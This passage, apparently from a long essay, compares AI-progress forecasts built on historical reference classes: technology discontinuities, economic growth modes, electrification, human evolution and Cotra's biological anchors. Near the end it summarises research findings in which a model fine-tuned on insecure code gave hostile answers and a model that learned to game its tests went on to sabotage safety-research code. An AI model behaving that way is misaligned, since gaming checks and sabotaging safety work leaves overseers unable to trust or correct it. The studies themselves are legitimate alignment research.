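For the ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out fields that failed, he also made the cautious estimate, which implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years. The limit of 1/130 came from assuming that only two developments in history had been as transformative as AGI would be. The figure for conjectures had the best data, but he considered that class the least informative of the four because proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI.

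He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class, yet the estimates based on it differ by a factor of more than 20. Agreeing on a reference class wouldn't have settled much, because two forecasters could both choose this one and still disagree about how closely AGI resembles the technologies in it that succeeded.

The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, the probability with *N* at 300 falls from 4.2 to 0.22 percent. It rises back to about 3 percent if ancient years count for less because technology advanced so slowly. Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years gives 8 percent, and counting growth in computing power gives 15 percent, because both were growing fast, so each year counts as more attempts. Davidson combined these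 versions using intuitive weights and estimated a probability of about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

The isolated person's ignorance matters more as time passes. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with *N* at 300 gives 2.6 percent for the next ten years, almost the same as the 2.7 percent it gave for the ten years after 2020. Yet by May 2026 an AI model could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Davidson listed the method's failure to account for such progress as a weakness and intended the result only as a starting point. His most useful conclusion may be that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon, so anyone who gave much less than 5 percent in 2021 must have thought from the beginning that it would probably take hundreds or thousands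 of years.

### How often do technologies jump?

AGI could arrive gradually or suddenly. The research group AI Impacts collected historical records of technological performance to find out how common sudden progress is. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, book production and the skill of chess programs.

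The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a machine's output was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new model produces 800 units, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump *large* if it equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

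Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treated this figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Most collections of historical cases are also unrepresentative, but in this one the direction of the bias is known. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, or a 2 percent chance in any twenty-year period. That rate is only a rough guide, since some of the records run for thousands of years and one covers only two years.

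*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused all the large, robust jumps, and several look less dramatic on closer inspection. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a huge advance for short messages, which had taken over a week by ship. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched at about the same time, was some 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating trend.

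The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a more useful precedent for AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record speed for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. The record then roughly quadrupled at once. AI could produce a similar jump if, for example, companies can't hand a whole job to an AI system until it does every part reliably.

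Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. They used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion developing them.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet's result is often described as a breakthrough, but the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

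The survey supports starting with a low probability that any particular measure of AI will jump ahead by a century's worth of progress. It is less informative about lasting changes in the rate of progress, which some of the records do contain. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a discovery in 1987.

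### Hunting, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided human history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth in the world economy, each far faster than the one before, and estimated how fast the next would be if the pattern continued.

Hanson used the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce. For most of history, De Long had inferred these from population, reasoning that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, giving 54 data points over two million years. Only two fall before 10,000 BC, so the growth rate for the whole hunting era rests on very little data.

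Hanson fitted two formulas to the series. One adds up several exponential terms. The other combines an old economy *x* with a new economy *y* as:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is a plain sum. The change from old to new is abrupt when *a* is large and very gradual when *a* is near zero.

| Period | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
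| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the flexible formula, the economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also included an earlier period, the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, and growth under hunting was about 150 times as fast as in that period. If the next transition speeds up growth by one of these factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

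Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the other formula, a plain sum, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The plain sum's average error on past data was 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the flexible formula, so there is little reason in the historical data to prefer either.

Hanson preferred the flexible formula to the plain sum, although the plain sum forecast the twentieth century better when he fitted both to the data up to 1900. World product grew by a factor of 37, compared with predictions of 35 from the plain sum and 22 from the flexible formula. The flexible formula has also done poorly since 2000. Its parameters imply that world product should have doubled in about 13 years from then, but it took 19.

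Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson gave the speed-ups as 60-fold to 250-fold. He forecast that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double every week to month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He estimated the timing by counting doublings. The economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which suggested that the next transition was overdue. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead would put it around 2075.

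### Steps or a smooth curve?

Whether history contains three transitions at all depends on the curve one fits to it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treated much the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy grows faster because more people make discoveries that everyone can use. Without random shocks, his model is roughly:

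growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the economy becomes infinite. With random shocks included, the median year for this is 2047.

Roodman knew that this is physically impossible. He took it as a sign that long-run growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. On his graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations", so there are no separate cases from which to calculate an average speed-up. Both models allow for explosive growth this century, but Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time depends on those revolutions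 being distinct steps in growth.

The smooth curve has also produced poor predictions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2020, population was growing by only about 1 percent a year. The curve had matched the past very well, but people in richer countries began having fewer children, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that they would.

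### Are three transitions a reference class?

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated Hanson's forecast in November 2008. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked why these transitions had happened, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work. Without answers, he saw no reason to expect a fourth transition to resemble the first three.

Yudkowsky compared this with Moore's law. The engineers who design chips have always thought at the speed of human neurons. If machines that think a million times faster take over the design work, the old rate of improvement no longer applies, even if it has held for decades. Yudkowsky would then predict only that progress speeds up, not by how much. He called this the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

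Hanson replied that he saw a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would *not* continue roughly as it had, which is a much more modest claim than the estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks suggests. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he also denied relying on surface resemblance. Much like Goodman, he held that the features that matter depend on the purpose of the comparison. Growth economists had spent decades working out which features of an economy affect innovation, and Hanson argued that humans, farming and industry are alike in those features.

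In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answered that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of category. Hanson called all of these events "singularities", and Yudkowsky argued that anyone who applies that word to AI has nearly accepted the forecast. He asked whether the category was really just "things that do sudden growth speedups". Hanson said that his concepts came from the growth literature and were not an arbitrary list of events.

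In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compared three reference classes for AI. A LessWrong user had grouped the belief in a coming machine intelligence with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0 percent of the time. Hanson had grouped AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if forced to choose a class, he would group it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which hardly anything went on as before. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI was similar to one of these classes and different from the others.

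Hanson's 1998 paper suggests that each way of growing may require an economy of a certain size, so farming and industry had to wait until the world economy was big enough. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, he argued that only an innovation affecting nearly every activity could speed up the whole economy. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that can replace human labour are an obvious candidate. This is a good argument for expecting AI to matter a great deal, but it doesn't depend on the measured speed-up from farming, and it gives no reason why the next speed-up should be 60-fold or 250-fold.

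Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against Hanson's numbers but is weaker against his broader claim. With three cases, or four counting brains, estimates of the size and date of another change in growth are little better than guesses. Still, growth has changed speed dramatically before, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure it can't happen again.

### Electricity as a single precedent

The case for electrification as a precedent owes much to the economic historian Paul David. His paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) addressed why productivity had barely risen even though American companies had widely adopted computers. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have asked the same question about electric power. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, when productivity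 surged after a forty-year wait.

David attributed the delay partly to how long old equipment lasted. A factory with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it, so electric power spread fastest in growing industries that were building new plants anyway. Engineers and managers also took years to learn how to rearrange production around separate motors.

David's comparison has had one test since, and it partly held up. Computers eventually raised American productivity growth in the mid-1990s, as a reader of David might have expected, but the boom lasted only about ten years.

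The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and by the term they meant that AI will change the economy over decades, at a pace set by people and institutions. They distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and argued that a laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up the later stages. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that it assisted with only about 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

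Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had taken up chatbots quickly, without waiting for their institutions to reorganise, and that AI could speed up AI research inside a few companies long before it spread through the rest of the economy. The history of electrification provides no evidence of how much this matters, because electric motors never designed better electric motors.

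A single precedent known in this much detail has an advantage over a count of 200 technologies, because a forecaster can check whether each cause of delay also applies to AI. The cost of scrapping old machinery explains part of the delay for electric power, but it probably matters much less for software that runs on computers people already own. The need to reorganise work may well apply to AI too. If only the second cause applies, that suggests a wait shorter than forty years, but a forecaster can't tell from the precedent how much of David's four decades each cause explains.

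### Ranking AI against past technologies

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In mid-2025, it asked them to estimate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale that compares AI directly with past technologies. On this scale, devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver, credit cards are a "technology of the decade" and electricity is a "technology of the century".

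The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The table shows the average probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| AI's impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade, or less (level 7 and below) | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| Technology of the century (level 8) | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
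| Technology of the millennium (level 9) | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch (level 10) | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

In 2025, 38 percent of the superforecasters picked "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, making it their most common choice. By 2026 their most common choice was "technology of the century", with 43 percent. Among experts who answered both times, the share choosing "century" rose from 38 to 53 percent.

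Opinions shifted less than these figures suggest, because someone who finds two neighbouring levels almost equally likely can switch between them after a small change of mind. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20. Three quarters of the participants ended up within one level of where they started. The public's opinions hardly changed, and they still expected less than either group did.

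These are opinions about which class AI belongs in, so they can't confirm that it belongs there. But they show that few forecasters expect AI to follow electricity in both the size and the timing of its effect. By 2040, ChatGPT will have been out for 18 years. Eighteen years after Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the power in American factories. Panelists who expect AI to match electricity by 2040 therefore expect an equally large effect to arrive sooner.

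## Human evolution as the only known origin of general intelligence

People also use the rise of humans, the highest level on Silver's scale, as a precedent for AI. Forecasters can compare electric power with many other technologies, but general intelligence, the ability to learn almost any mental task, has appeared only once as far as anyone knows. People draw at least four conclusions from that event: that general intelligence is possible, that a certain amount of search or computation is enough to produce it, that ability can rise suddenly, and that a trained system may not keep the goals it was trained for. Each conclusion needs separate evidence, and most depend on how one describes the event.

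### From possible to easy

A single instance is enough to show that something is possible, so it doesn't matter here that one case gives no measure of spread. Human brains are physical objects, and they came about without a designer. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared them in 1976 to birds, bats and insects, which had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. (One also has to assume that a computer can do whatever it is in a brain that produces intelligence.)

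People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, so an example in nature doesn't show that engineers will match it soon. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI should nonetheless come fairly soon, because engineers can plan ahead and evolution can't. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that this argument assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved, because nobody exists on the others to observe the failures. This *observation selection effect* makes the evidence look the same under both hypotheses.

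Finding human intelligence on Earth is not evidence about how often it evolves on planets like ours, because people could only have existed on a planet where it did. Echolocation is different, since people could have existed on a planet without bats. If someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets like ours, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

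That reasoning follows the *self-sampling assumption*, under which observers should reason as if they had been drawn at random from all the observers in their reference class. Some philosophers add the *self-indication assumption*, under which observers should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers, its odds rise by the same factor, and no fossil evidence could outweigh that. People who follow this rule and give any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them must also become certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom thought some people would object to drawing such strong conclusions from almost no evidence, and they examined what the biological record shows without the rule.

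The most helpful part of that record is *convergent evolution*, in which lineages independently develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

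Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so the selection effect doesn't explain why we observe these animals. They are additional precedents for part of the path to general intelligence, and good evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to tool use was not extremely improbable.

Cases where intelligence evolved separately, such as the octopus, don't settle how hard the earliest and latest steps toward human intelligence were. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor that octopuses and humans share may have had some lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Octopus brains may also work in a way that can't be extended to human ability, much as a chess program can't be extended to writing a novel. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

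### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution to argue in 1983 that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Earth will be habitable for a period of the same order. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of the Sun, so this looks like a coincidence. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. But if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that human evolution had depended on one or two *hard steps*, each normally taking longer than the time available.

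Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose *n* hard steps have to happen in order during a habitable period *t*, each with a tiny, constant chance per year. On the rare planets where all of them happen, their dates are like *n* points scattered at random over the period and then sorted. The points divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average date of step number *m* is:

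m × t/(n + 1)

The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the steps. Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare runs where the burglar succeeds, the three hardest locks take about the same time, because a run in which any of them took long would have failed. The timing of a success can therefore indicate roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

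If the Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years, humans arrived about 80 percent of the way through, which fits four steps. Watson thought this too simple, because life had to wait for the planet to change. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after bacteria began to produce it by photosynthesis, and it took another billion years or so to get from the first complex cells to the conditions that allowed large animals. With a total wait of Δ, the average date of the last step becomes:

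(n × t + Δ)/(n + 1)

Between two and three evolutionary steps best fit a wait of 1.5 billion years. One is the emergence of humans, and Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. A step is thought improbable mainly because it seems to have happened only once, but they offer other explanations for that. Later lineages may have taken the same step and died out without trace, or the first lineage may have filled the niche and kept others out. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the organelles that perform photosynthesis. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing separately within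 the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them.

On this view, humans evolved late because the environment took billions of years to become suitable for them. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but the two accounts make different predictions. If Watson is right, planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be so rare that astronomers will almost certainly find none. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop such atmospheres, given enough time.

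Much of this dispute hardly matters for AI, because engineers don't have to recreate early steps such as photosynthesis. The steps that matter came after nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom inferred from the model that at most one hard step is likely to fall within the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Watson thinks one did, since he sees no other reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply that tool use, problem solving and social learning all exist in other animals, so the human difference may be one of degree. If Watson is right, AI researchers would face this hard step too.

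AI research has since provided evidence without this selection effect, because people would have existed to observe the result even if the research had failed. Language was long proposed as what separates humans from other apes, and engineers have now produced fluent language by training neural networks to predict text. This counts against the idea that only an astronomically unlikely design can handle language. It is weaker evidence about how hard it was for language to originate, because the networks learned from text that humans had already written.

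### How much computation did it take?

Treating evolution as a search for intelligent designs, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat it. They put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10²⁵ at any one time. To simulate a billion years of that neural activity within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the requirement by leaving out selection for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would cut it by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten.

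Ajeya Cotra built her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy on such estimates, which she called *biological anchors*. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Two of the anchors count nature's computation directly, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- The *evolution anchor* covers every ancestor since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, each with a brain like a nematode worm's, performing about 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP.
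- The *lifetime anchor* covers one person growing up. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which makes 10²⁴ FLOP.

The lifetime and evolution figures are both reasonable answers to the question of how much computation produced an adult human mind, yet the evolution figure is 10¹⁷ times larger. The lifetime figure starts with a baby whose genes already contain the results of evolution, while the evolution figure also counts the computation in the nervous systems of all earlier animals, including worms. Better data on neurons would do little to narrow this gap, because the disagreement is about which event to use as the precedent.

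Cotra also used four anchors between these extremes. Three are based on a neural network roughly the size of a brain and differ in how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The fourth is based on a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The table shows the medians and weights as summarised in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The lifetime median is higher than the raw count because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's and because 10²⁴ FLOP was already close to what developers could afford.

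| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machine-learning models had always needed longer than humans to learn a task. She combined these requirements with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and arrived at roughly a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

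### How the forecast has fared

That median now looks much too late to most people who follow the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander examined what went wrong, using a comparison of the model with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected better algorithms to make each operation about 1.3 times as useful every year, and the actual figure was about 3. *Effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

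Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on a single study of image recognition, which measured how quickly the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen. She assumed that progress on transformative AI would be even slower, and noted that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program. The model's most damaging error therefore came from a close precedent in image recognition, not from human evolution.

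A rough calculation shows how strongly the forecast depends on growth in training compute. The language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Reaching the middle of Cotra's range, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, would take about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra expected growth to slow, which is one reason her median was later than 2041. Going from the lifetime median to the evolution median would take 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. When someone reran a later version of the model with the measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

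The same figures put effective compute past the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025. Since the economy did not start growing ten times as fast, that median was probably too low. None of the higher anchors has been tested yet. Cotra found that weighting all the anchors equally hardly changed her median date, and Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days barely changes it either. The extreme anchors largely cancelled out, so the success of the forecast's general approach is weak evidence about whether evolution or childhood is the right comparison.

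Yudkowsky criticised the report at the time. According to *Bio Anchors*, he placed the proper comparison for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. But he distrusted the whole method because he expected researchers to find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. They had not found one by early 2026, and progress had come mostly from scaling up the existing approach. He was still right to expect AI sooner than the report did.

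### Did human ability jump?

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument from evolution to sudden progress in *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 post included in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He imagined two observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans but have never seen intelligence at work. The sceptic knows how slowly natural selection builds anything complicated and supposes that brains might be somewhat faster. The believer suggests they could be a thousand times faster. That estimate sounds absurd given what the observers have seen so far, but it is far too low. Someone who extrapolates from the history of human engineering might underestimate AI in the same way.

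Hanson replied that a better brain could not spread from early humans to chimpanzees, so it could spread only as humans multiplied. Among humans, rivals copy useful inventions, which limits how far ahead the inventor can get. He also attributed most of humanity's power to culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to. People with brains much like ours lived as hunters for hundreds of thousands of years, and in Hanson's growth series their economy doubled only about every 230,000 years.

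Whether the rise of humans was sudden depends on what we measure. Brain size roughly tripled over about three million years, which is fast for evolution but smooth. Tools and population barely changed for most of human history, then changed a great deal in the last ten thousand years, with little change in the brain. Yudkowsky can reply that the brain must have mattered, because chimpanzees never built up a culture like ours, even when people raised them at home. But this shows only that humans needed both a better brain and accumulated culture. Because the better brain came first and culture accumulated afterwards, we can't learn from this single history how much a better brain would achieve in a world where culture has already accumulated.

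The AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a more specific explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection changes the genome once per generation, or about every 25 years. In that time, a brain learns continuously for nearly 800 million seconds, but most of what it learns is lost when the person dies. Once humans could pass on much of their knowledge through language, it began to accumulate, and their abilities rose rapidly. Neural network training has no such bottleneck to remove, because it changes the network's knowledge directly and developers can copy the result. Language models also start with much of human culture in their training data.

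This is a good reason not to expect AI to make a jump like the human one from the same cause. It doesn't rule out a jump from another cause, and Pope himself thought AI progress could speed up sharply if AI contributed to AI research.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily AI systems could share what they learn, and so far trained models fit Hanson's picture better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, notes that sharing what one neural network has learned with another has proved fairly easy. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes merge two versions of a model by averaging their internal numbers. This makes it harder to confine an insight to one system.

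Progress has also been mostly smooth. Astral Codex Ten counts only two changes in the trends: the computation used in training began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task that AI systems can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers let models use more computation on each answer. Neither change was anything like the jump from chimpanzees to humans. But human researchers directed the work during nearly all of this period, so the record can't show what happens once AI systems take over most of it.

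### Did humans keep evolution's goal?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that training an AI system towards a goal doesn't make it want that goal. Natural selection favoured only *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of a creature's genes in later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Yet it produced people who care about food, sex, friendship and much else, and who use contraception. If an AI system likewise learns substitutes for the goal its developers trained it on, it could pursue them at the expense of that goal when it gains new options. Yudkowsky stressed that this is what happened in "the only case we know about".

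Even the claim that humans diverged from evolution's goal depends on the measure used. With more than eight billion people alive, human genes have been extremely successful, and the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that evolution had succeeded at aligning humans with its goal. Yet most people now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population steady, and hardly anyone treats this as a personal failure. Population size measures reproductive success so far, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what people want, and the evidence supports it.

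Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argue that training should be compared with learning within one person's life rather than with evolution.

| Process | What it changes | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes, which shape how a brain will learn | Survival and reproduction |
| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in the brain, which hold knowledge and habits | Signals in the brain, such as pleasure, pain and surprise |
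| Training a neural network | Numbers in the network, which hold knowledge and habits | A score for each output |

Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly install a concern for something like family reputation, because the brain has to learn that concept first. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's hundred trillion or more connections, but it can set up simple signals, such as pleasure at a sweet taste. In Pope and Turner's joint account, a baby who happens to drink juice gets such a signal, which strengthens whatever thoughts led to the drink, and the child gradually comes to want juice.

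This changes how one reads a standard example, people's love of ice cream. On the evolutionary account, people love it because selection gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served fitness in the past and no longer does. Pope points out that nobody loves ice cream before tasting it. A modern child eats some, the brain's reward system responds, and the child learns to want more. An ancestral hunter and a modern child learned separately, from different foods, and each came to like what had been rewarding, so the example does not involve a single brain that was trained in one environment and then moved to another.

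Learning within a lifetime seems a closer precedent for AI than evolution in terms of mechanism, since it adjusts the same connections that produce behaviour. It also offers billions of cases instead of one. These cases are highly correlated, though, because people share nearly the same genes and the same reward system, and no AI system has either.

The closer precedent is also only partly reassuring. People don't simply adopt the brain's reward signal as their goal. Many avoid heroin because they know how rewarding it would be. Turner takes this to show that rewards shape a learner's values without becoming what it values. If so, developers can't assume that a system will seek high scores for their own sake, or that it will value what the scores were meant to encourage. Most children grow up to care about other people, but their reward systems evolved, and nobody fully understands them.

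Experiments on trained models now test the question more directly than either precedent does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class.

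Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests that scored it. The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away.

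Yudkowsky's general claim holds in both experiments, since the models learned more than the behaviour that training rewarded. But what they learned changed with the context in which they practised that behaviour, much as Pope and Turner would expect. The developers could control that context, whereas natural selection had no comparable way to give a brain information about what a reward was for.

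Neither experiment covers the situation that most worries Yudkowsky, in which a learner becomes able to remake its surroundings. For most of human history, wanting sex and caring for children served fitness well enough, and an observer would have seen little sign of trouble. Reliable contraception came only after hundreds of thousands of years. Evolution is still the only example of a training process whose product later gained that ability.

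## How forecasters of AI progress have scored

Arguments from evolution mostly concern events that nobody can check yet, but since 2021 several groups have collected numerical, near-term forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. Many of these forecasts concern *benchmarks*, sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. On most benchmarks, AI improved faster than the typical forecaster expected.

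In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was 68. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower at recognising images altered to fool a model.

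The miss on MATH was partly bad luck, because the score of 50.3 percent came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind also limited how wide some of the distributions could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without any such limit. They gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent by then.

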